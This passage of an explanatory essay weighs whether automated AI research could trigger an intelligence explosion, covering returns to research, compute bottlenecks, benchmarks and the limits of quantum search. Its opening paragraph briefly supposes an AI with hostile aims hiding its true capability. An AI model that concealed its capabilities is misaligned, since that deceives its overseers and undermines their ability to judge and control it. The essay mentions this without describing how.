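Yudkowsky also objects to measuring the change by economic output. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the technology works, and an AI system with hostile aims might hide how capable it was. In either case, output could stay flat while AI's abilities rose smoothly. The four-year doubling is therefore a clearer test of how AI affects the economy than of how AI itself improves.

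### Do good ideas run out?

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the growth itself, whether gradual or sudden. The first is that the claim of sustained growth of this kind is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Hanson's figures weaken this objection somewhat, since growth rates have risen enormously before, though only twice.

Good ideas also become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 although each unit of research effort became 18 times less productive. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty. The usual reply, as with Jones's model, is that AI also multiplies the number of researchers.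 The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* accepts that research productivity is falling sharply, but cites a similar reply by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

A third objection is that bottlenecks would limit the speedup. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of a process's time become instantaneous and the rest take as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times faster. This is a serious problem for the practical reading, but the modest one could still hold.

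The fourth reason is physical constraints such as energy, capital and the size of atoms. They make an eventual slowdown certain, but they do not imply that it would happen near the human level.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. If intelligence had kept pace with transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, a claim few people would accept.

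This argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so steady growth in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had already noted that any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds can be rescaled, for example by taking logarithms, into one on which it fails. For invention, the useful scale would be the number or value of discoveries, and game ratings are weak evidence of either.

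### Exponentials and S-curves

The physicist Modis (2012) argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Natural growth is proportional both to how much has already grown and to how much growth remains, as with rabbits in a fenced field. It follows an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, is steepest halfway and then levels off. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and Thorstad recalls a 1960 model in which it reached infinity in 2026. It is now a little over eight billion and growing more slowly.

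Modis then estimates that at least a sevenfold increase is still to come, because an exponential and its S-curve differ by 15 per cent when the S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling. He uses American oil production to estimate a maximum of about fourteenfold. He concludes that none of the trends behind the singularity has enough growth left to be alarming.

Kurzweil replies that a new technology starts its own S-curve as the old one levels off, so the overall trend continues. Modis answers that the series of small curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. He is right that any finite machine has some ceiling. But the early part of an S-curve does not show how high its ceiling is, and his sevenfold and fourteenfold figures assume that the trends are already near the bend.

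Modis's own forecasts show how hard it is to predict where growth will level off. When Intel's newest processor had about three billion transistors, he predicted that counts would grow less than eightfold, which would keep them below about 24 billion. Thorstad reports that the best circuits of 2022 had 114 billion. Modis also expected internet use outside America and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent within ten years, though he thought it would rise again later. More than two-thirds of the world's people are now online. These misses leave little reason to trust his estimate of how much growth remains, though they do not refute S-curves.

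### Whose clock, and how much room above

Whether discovery would seem instantaneous depends partly on the observer. Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs in a virtual world. If faster hardware speeds up the programs and their surroundings equally, the only change they notice is that the outside world appears to slow down. A discovery that takes a century of their time still feels like a century's work. People outside would see results arrive faster and faster until they could no longer follow them, and might then be unable to tell intelligence from noise. Possibly nobody would observe an intelligence explosion. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely, because the programs could compare their speed with that of processes that hadn't sped up, and because changes to their algorithms would make a noticeable difference.

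For someone waiting for a new drug, what matters is how much time passes in the outside world. Speeding up only the thinker may shorten that wait only so far because, as Hutter points out, an accelerated agent can reflect more on each observation but receives fewer observations per unit of thought, and there may be a limit to what it can do with them.

Intelligence may have an upper limit. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy, and thinking faster cannot improve on it. Chess has one too, although no practical computer could calculate it. Hutter's formal measure scores an agent from 0 to 1 by how well it achieves goals across all computable environments. The top score goes to AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer can run, and real systems could only approach that score. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the top but cannot rule it out.

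A jump in intelligence might also produce a much smaller jump in discovery. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who picks the best available hypothesis with probability b and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction u of the hypotheses would pay off, the chance of choosing a useful one is

b + (1 − b)u

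A perfect chooser has b = 1. When u is 0.1, it finds useful hypotheses about five times as often as a researcher whose b is 0.1. However rare useful hypotheses are, its advantage can't exceed the ratio of the two values of b, which is ten here and would be a thousand if human researchers had a b of 0.001. The model also assumes that both choose from the same list of hypotheses and take equally long over each test. The first assumption would not hold if a superintelligence thought of hypotheses nobody else had considered.

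### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

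Seventeen participants described a gradual route, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then at parts of AI research and finally at all of it. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought steady improvement would be enough, whereas academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas. Participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews and mentioned computing power as a constraint in 11. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate.

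The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view, because the sample was small and not random. The study team invited 182 people, and ten of those who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. The company staff had seen more of the newest systems, but they also had more reason to believe in them. The team defined an intelligence explosion for participants as exponential growth that eventually sustains itself without people, so participants could accept that one was possible without expecting a sudden jump.

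### The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

The most striking recent rise in scores came on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. People could solve all of its environments, but the leading AI systems at the time scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize. Thorstad had suggested an earlier test in the same series as a possible measure of intelligence, so a sceptic cannot easily dismiss the result.

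This rise is not evidence of a discontinuity, however. The test was only eight months old, so there was almost no earlier trend to depart from, and steady improvement can produce the same rise. If a system's odds of success double every month, a score of 1 per cent becomes 14 per cent after four months and 72 per cent after eight. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so a change of setup alone can move a score by 30 points. These scores do not measure how well a system can choose a research problem or design an experiment.

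The length of tasks that AI can complete has been tracked for longer. Several researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues cited METR's time horizon, which had been rising exponentially, and some put it at one to two hours of programming work. By the end of 2026, the best systems were often completing tasks of a day or more. If a day is eight working hours, the time horizon doubled two or three times in about 15 months. That is fast, but it doesn't require a jump. The measure also partly meets Thorstad's request for evidence of performance that rises exponentially.

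So far, the order of events fits Christiano's prediction better than Yudkowsky's, because AI systems that do part of AI research have arrived before any that can do all of it. Yudkowsky's position allows for this, since he thinks a smooth trend can still have sudden effects. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper about a benchmark, but going from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of improvement is the same.

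## How strong the feedback in automated AI research is

AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. Whether progress speeds up as they take over the rest depends on how much each improvement helps find the next one. Several economists and forecasters have tried to measure this, and most study only software, meaning algorithms, training data and code. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a company can put an improved AI system to work on its successor almost at once, whereas better chips take years to manufacture and install.

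### The condition for acceleration

Models of this software loop usually start from Charles Jones's equation for research:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software. Researchers usually measure it as efficiency, so A doubles when a system needs half as much computing to do the same work. E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much more labour speeds up research. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they partly duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the amount of labour stays constant, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^β.

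Now suppose AI systems do all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives

dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β)

where c is a constant. This is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ, the benefit of extra researchers, is larger than β, the growing difficulty of research. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, so acceleration requires an r above 1. The link with the growth exponent is

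p = 1 + β(r − 1)

If r is above 1, so is p, and the two are equal when β is 1. The advantage of r is that we can estimate it from past data. Roughly, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings need 2, 6 and 18 papers and take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many, the first three need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers and take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. Infinitely many of these faster doublings would fit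 into eight months, as in Solomonoff's series. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software still becomes about 30 times more efficient within a year.

### Estimates of r

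Eth and Davidson of the research group Forethought based their estimate on several fields of computing. Another group, Epoch AI, had found a central value of 1.4 for image recognition, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central values for other software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson raised these figures to a best guess of about 1 to 4, because the figures leave out most gains in what AI systems can do, as well as gains from fine-tuning and better tools. They then cut the estimate to about 0.5 to 2, because the past gains came while computing power was growing fast and researchers may have needed that growth to find them.

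In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the number of published papers to measure research effort in image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The range for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71. They also measured effort by combining OpenAI's staff numbers with its spending on computing since 2022. This measure grew slightly faster than efficiency, which puts r at about 0.96.

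Those estimates concern how efficiently companies can train AI systems. The number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run depends instead on how efficiently each one runs after training. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives most weight to this running efficiency and gets a result of 1.07 by comparing efficiency gains with staff growth at leading AI companies.

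| Estimate | Software | Measure of research effort | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | AI in general, chips fixed | mainly numbers of researchers | – | 0.5–2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | image recognition | papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | – |
| Tadepalli | language models, mainly running costs | staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

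All of these numbers depend on rough stand-ins for research effort. For example, a count of language papers leaves out the work on image recognition that contributed much to residual connections, a design feature language models use. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academic research would raise r, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the companies. However, some of the progress credited to software may have come from growth in computing power, which would lower r. On this evidence, r could plausibly be above or below 1.

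### What an r above 1 would do

Chan and colleagues calculated how fast the feedback loop would run if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates held. The averages for the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so p is about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. After 8.5 doublings, the growth rate is ten times higher. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, AI software would improve as much in about five weeks as it would in a year at today's pace.

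The modest reading requires a tenfold speed-up, though this one applies only to AI software. The calculation also leaves out any jump at the moment of full automation, which could be large. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI systems use around 500,000 on a day's worth of research, so the computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way in this estimate and assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

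If each doubling kept taking 76 per cent as long as the last, all the doublings after the ninth would take less than two months in total, and A would become infinite before the end of month 19, which is not believable. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits.

Those limits might still be a long way off. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI research is fully automated. The computing power effectively available for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this amounts to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that pace. Making that much progress in a year or two would be extraordinary, but the gain would be finite.

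### How much of the research AI does now

All of this assumes full automation, which no company has reached. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how close it has come. Between January 2025 and May 2026, the share of its approved code that AI wrote rose from a few per cent to over 80 per cent. Code is only part of research, so the company also sorted its model development into 378 kinds of task and weighted them by staff time. The share of this work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

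Other companies are moving the same way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. AI systems are also getting better at research decisions. In Anthropic's tests of choosing the next research step, the Claude models of 2025 did better than human researchers half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Choosing which problems deserve attention remains mainly human work, according to Chen, Wang and Qu's *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers.

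In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether the partly automated loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They took r to be about 1, since efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. At that value, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

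They put the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude now made them about four times as productive. A gain of 9 per cent a point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain.

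Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which each new model seems to have helped more than the last, so the latest point may be worth more than that. The result is also compatible with an r above 1, because AI that does a quarter of the research may not be able to sustain an acceleration that AI doing all of it could.

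### More researchers or better ones

In Jones's equation, researchers are interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. It would mean that some number of first-year computing students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, defined here as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks faster and faster, but the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks. Acceleration lasts only if returns are above 1 for both, and the lower return determines how fast it is.

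The estimate of 1.07 covers efficiency. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. The horizon has recently doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to better software. The lengths of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before. Tadepalli combines these figures with an assumption about how far progress on one task can make up for slow progress on another, and estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

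In 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, both returns were above 1. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy to estimate one. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since its return was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains produced a lasting acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Whether AI research takes off may therefore depend more on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run than on how clever it becomes.

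### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, which may be the most serious bottleneck. AI researchers test ideas by training models. In 2024, about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and other work that did not directly train a released model. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million extra AI researchers would have to share the same machines.

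How much this matters depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Ho and Whitfill first consider a case in which more labour always helps but computing accounts for two-thirds of research input. Every estimate of r then falls to a third of its original value, and even the estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63.

A harsher case sets a ceiling on research speed. Suppose research effort depends on labour L and computing K in the form

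F = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

with both starting at 1. If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks to nothing as L grows, and F cannot exceed (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 2^5, or 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar figure: with this ρ, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. That would be more than enough for the modest reading, but it would rule out endless acceleration.

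Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case is closer to the truth by looking at how AI companies' use of labour and computing changed with the relative prices of the two. They got conflicting answers depending on what they assumed about experiments. Labour replaced computing easily if experiments could stay the same size, but hardly at all if useful experiments had to grow along with the largest training runs. Under the second assumption, better algorithms do not remove the bottleneck, because they make the largest runs more powerful at the same rate as they reduce the computing a given experiment needs. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

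The disagreement is then mainly about whether small experiments can show what will work at a large scale. Forethought argues that they often can, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also design better experiments, catch errors before a run starts and stop it once the result is clear.

Other evidence suggests that progress depends on large experiments. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing to find and validate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without later innovations. The researchers explained a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but innovations that work equally well at every scale contributed only a factor of about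 2.6. If only those innovations counted, Tadepalli's figure for efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1. The lower figure may be too pessimistic, because companies that expected ever more computing power had little reason to look for methods that work without it.

Better software could also ease the shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. Forethought gives the example of algorithms efficient enough to train a model the size of GPT-3, an early OpenAI system, on a laptop. As algorithms improved, a fixed stock of chips could run more and more experiments, perhaps enough to keep efficiency rising fast. But that would not be enough if useful experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

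In practice, the supply of chips is growing. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Forethought therefore thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than the software loop alone would suggest. But a loop that includes chip factories and power stations is slower, and local opposition can delay it. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects after local protests.

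### Data and tasks that resist automation

AI systems also need training data, and the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Companies have partly solved this problem in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Chen and colleagues find that this self-training works where a program can check the answers but gives worse results elsewhere. Much of AI research can be checked this way, because a test run shows fairly quickly whether a change made training faster.

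Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks concerns a different problem, tasks that AI cannot do. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model development than with others, causing growth spurts that later fade. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, improving only one of them can at most double overall efficiency. Some parts also have limited room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

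Such tasks do not necessarily stop progress from accelerating. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, yet progress can keep speeding up if the human share shrinks fast enough. Davidson and three other economists reach a similar conclusion about research on software and hardware together. But nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate. If choosing research directions is one of them, faster programming will help less and less.

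### Training runs and the limits of parallel work

Some steps take time no matter how many researchers there are. Training a leading model can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' tenfold scenario, efficiency would be doubling about every two weeks by month 17, so it would double more than six times during a single three-month run. Progress that fast would have to come mainly from changes that do not require training from scratch, or the runs would have to get much shorter.

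Forethought suggests that if training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could use a factor of three to finish sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. During very fast progress, it would have a strong reason to finish sooner, since a slow run would produce a system that was already out of date. Training time is therefore more likely to delay an acceleration than to prevent one, at least until the generation time reaches its minimum.

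Trammell (2026) raises a more general objection in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds, some of which depend on the results of earlier ones. The usual models leave out this limit, so in them enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed.

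In AI research too, many experiments can run side by side, but each contains steps that must wait for earlier ones. A company also can't try every possible model at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and fit the pieces together. AI researchers can share memories and code instantly, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

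The tools that divide and coordinate research are a technology too, and they can improve. Trammell gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example. If r is above 1, the outcome then depends on how fast these tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual result holds and progress accelerates.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
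- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, without making it rise indefinitely.

Nobody has measured which is most likely. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, to see at what group size adding agents stops helping. Until someone runs such a test, an estimate of r above 1 is not enough to show that an explosion would happen, or when. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce one.

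### Gains that stay within AI research

An acceleration in AI research might not spread to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. The software loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could keep getting better at making AI more efficient while its ability to design drugs or run a laboratory improved slowly.

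Suppose each doubling of efficiency improves AI's skill at AI research by the same amount, but improves its skill in biology by only half as much as the previous doubling did. Its skill in biology then levels off, however fast the doublings come.

Differences in feedback could produce such a pattern. An AI researcher can change a training program and soon measure the effect, but a biologist may wait months for a noisy and expensive result. Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid gains mainly in software, mathematics, games and similar fields, where a program can check the work. Computational chemistry might also see breakthroughs, while messier subjects advance slowly.

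Narrow progress could also lead to broad progress. An AI system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use. Either would make AI more useful in fields where data are scarce.

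## Which problems a quantum computer solves faster

Automated research still depends on calculations, some of which would take any ordinary computer longer than the age of the universe. The argument's second premise is that quantum computers can do every calculation an invention depends on in a reasonable time. Quantum speed-up is the reduction in steps from using a quantum computer instead of an ordinary one to solve a problem. It is enormous for factoring large numbers, much smaller for searching an unordered list, and close to nothing for sorting a list.

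### Qubits, interference and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, has an amplitude for 0 and another for 1. Amplitudes can be negative or complex numbers, and the chance of measuring each value is the square of its amplitude's size. If neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in a superposition. Measuring the qubit ends the superposition, giving 0 or 1 and leaving the qubit with that value.

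Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can cancel. One standard operation, the Hadamard transform, takes a qubit that is certainly 0 and gives it an amplitude of 1/√2 for each value. Measuring it now would be like tossing a coin. If we instead apply the operation again before measuring, the amplitude for 1 has two contributions, +½ and −½, which add up to zero. The amplitude for 0 has two contributions of +½, which add up to 1, so the measurement is certain to give 0. Tossing a coin a second time, by contrast, leaves the result just as random. Physicists call this cancellation and reinforcement "interference", and quantum algorithms rely on it.

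A set of n qubits has an amplitude for each of the 2^n possible n-bit strings. For 300 qubits, that is more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe. People sometimes wrongly conclude from such numbers that a quantum computer tries all answers at once and reads off the right one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has parodied press accounts in which such a machine could "instantly" break codes by trying every key.

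This picture is wrong about how the answer is read off. Measuring an equal superposition of all possible answers gives one of them at random, and, as Aaronson remarks in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, picking a random answer doesn't require a computer. In 1973, Alexander Holevo published a proof that nobody can extract more than n bits of information from n qubits, however many amplitudes describe them.

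Grabowska and Gunia treat Holevo's theorem as a reason to doubt that quantum computers could solve the hardest search problems. The theorem limits the information that can be read from 100 qubits to 100 bits, which rules out reading the results for all 2^100 candidates. But 100 bits are enough to identify one right answer, so the theorem alone doesn't justify the doubt. The harder task is to make the wrong answers cancel out and the right one reinforce itself, without knowing in advance which is which.

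The Bernstein–Vazirani problem is a simple case where this works. A black box hides a string s of n bits. Given any n-bit string x, it returns whether the number of places where s and x both have a 1 is odd or even. An ordinary program needs n queries to find s, but a quantum computer needs only one, as the textbook *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) explains. The quantum computer queries the box with an equal superposition of all 2^n strings, which flips the sign of the amplitude of every string whose answer is "odd". Hadamard transforms on all the qubits then make the contributions to every string except s cancel, so a measurement gives s with certainty.

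How many times faster a quantum computer is depends on the size of the input. In this example, the advantage is a factor of 10 when s has 10 bits and a factor of 1,000 when it has 1,000. The important comparison is therefore how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. For small inputs, a quantum computer is usually slower and more expensive than an ordinary one.

### Shor's algorithm

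Peter Shor's 1994 factoring algorithm is the most famous large speed-up. It turns factoring into the problem of finding how many steps a sequence takes to repeat. To factor 15, take the powers of 2 and keep only the remainders after dividing by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on, repeating every 4 steps. Raising 2 to half that period gives 2², or 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, which are the factors of 15.

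In general, let N be the number to factor, a the base of the powers and r the period. Then a^r − 1 is a multiple of N, and it splits into (a^(r/2) − 1) times (a^(r/2) + 1). Each part usually shares a factor with N, which an ordinary computer can find quickly. If r is odd or the factors are trivial, the computer tries another a. The slow part is finding r, which can have hundreds of digits when N does.

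A quantum computer finds r as follows.

1. It puts one set of qubits into an equal superposition of a huge range of exponents x, and computes the remainder of a^x in a second set.
2. Measuring the second set gives one remainder at random. The first set keeps only the exponents that produce that remainder, and these lie exactly r apart.
3. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform makes the amplitudes reinforce one another at values that reveal the spacing, and nearly cancel everywhere else.
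4. A measurement gives one of those values, from which an ordinary computer works out r, perhaps after a few repetitions.

The number of steps Shor's algorithm needs to factor a number N grows roughly as the cube of the number of digits in N. For the best known ordinary method, it grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits. A large enough quantum computer could therefore break much of the encryption that protects online commerce. A 2026 design would need 100,000 physical qubits to break RSA-2048, a common form of that encryption. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson recalls telling the researchers behind the design to change their paper's title, because journalists would think they had already broken RSA-2048.

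Few inventions depend on factoring, however. To speed up invention in general, quantum computers also need to help with problems that have no repeating pattern.

### Grover's search

Suppose exactly one of N candidates is right, and the only way to find it is to run a yes-or-no check. An ordinary computer needs about N/2 checks on average. Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that needs only about (π/4)√N, or 0.79√N. *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* (Zalka, 2008) gives the full steps, which are as follows.

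1. Give every candidate the same amplitude, 1/√N.
2. Run the check on the whole superposition in a way that flips the sign of the right candidate's amplitude. A measurement now would still find it with a chance of only 1/N, because squaring removes the sign.
3. Reflect every amplitude about the average of them all, so that one lying below the average moves the same distance above it. (This takes a Hadamard transform on every qubit, a sign flip for every string except the one with only zeros, and another round of Hadamard transforms.)
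4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 0.79√N times, then measure.

With four candidates, every amplitude starts at ½. The check changes the right candidate's amplitude to −½, which lowers the average to ¼. Reflection then changes the three wrong amplitudes from ½ to 0 and the right one from −½ to 1, so a single check finds the answer with certainty.

When N is large, the right amplitude grows from 1/√N to about 3/√N, then 5/√N, gaining roughly 2/√N in each round. The chance of success is the square of the amplitude, so k rounds give a chance of about 4k²/N, compared with k/N for k ordinary checks. A million candidates take about 785 rounds instead of half a million checks. Running too many rounds lowers the chance of success, because the reflections start to shrink the right amplitude again. In the example with four candidates, a second round reduces the chance from 100 to 25 per cent.

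### Why the square root is the limit

Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that any quantum algorithm needs at least some fixed multiple of √N checks to search an unstructured list of N candidates. They compare two runs of the same algorithm, one where no candidate is right and one where a single candidate, y, is. A measurement can tell these cases apart only if the two runs end in clearly different states.

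At each check, the algorithm's amplitudes are spread over the candidates, and their squares add up to 1. The algorithm has no advance information about which candidate is y, so on average y's squared amplitude is 1/N, which corresponds to an amplitude of 1/√N. Changing the answer for y from no to yes can flip the sign of this amplitude, which moves the state by at most 2/√N. The steps between checks don't change the distance between states, so after T checks the two runs are at most about 2T/√N apart. This distance is close to zero unless T is comparable to √N.

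The basic version of this proof shows that an algorithm needs at least 0.71√N checks to be certain of success, slightly fewer than Grover's algorithm uses. Zalka closed the gap by showing that no algorithm has a better chance of success than Grover's for any given number of checks up to about 0.79√N. According to *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026), a faster search requires changing the problem, for example by asking only which part of the list contains the answer.

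The table below compares the two kinds of computer when both make a million checks a second.

| Candidates | Ordinary computer, on average | Grover's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2^40 | 6 days | 0.8 seconds |
| 2^60 | 18,000 years | 14 minutes |
| 2^80 | 19 billion years | 10 days |
| 2^100 | 20 million billion years | 28 years |
| 2^120 | 2 × 10^22 years | 29,000 years |

For 2^60 or 2^80 candidates, Grover's square-root speedup makes an infeasible search feasible. But each extra 20 bits multiplies the algorithm's running time by about a thousand, and 2^100 candidates require about 9 × 10^14 steps. If each step had to simulate a new design, and took a second instead of a millionth of a second, the search would take 28 million years.

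A hundred ordinary computers finish a search a hundred times sooner than one, but Zalka proved that S quantum computers working together can be only about √S times faster than one. They reach that limit by dividing up the list and searching separately. A hundred quantum computers would therefore cut the search from 28 years to 2.8. Finishing in a day, as the practical reading of "instantaneous" requires, would take about a hundred million quantum computers.

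These figures describe blind search, which inventors rarely use. An engineer designing a wing doesn't test random shapes, and a superintelligence would presumably waste even fewer trials. Because of the square-root limit, a quantum computer cannot make up for having no idea where to look, but the limit does not imply that any particular invention must take long.

### P, NP and BQP

Whether a better quantum algorithm could avoid the limit is a question about classes of problems. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an ordinary computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An NP problem may have 2^n candidate solutions for an input of length n, too many to try when n is large.

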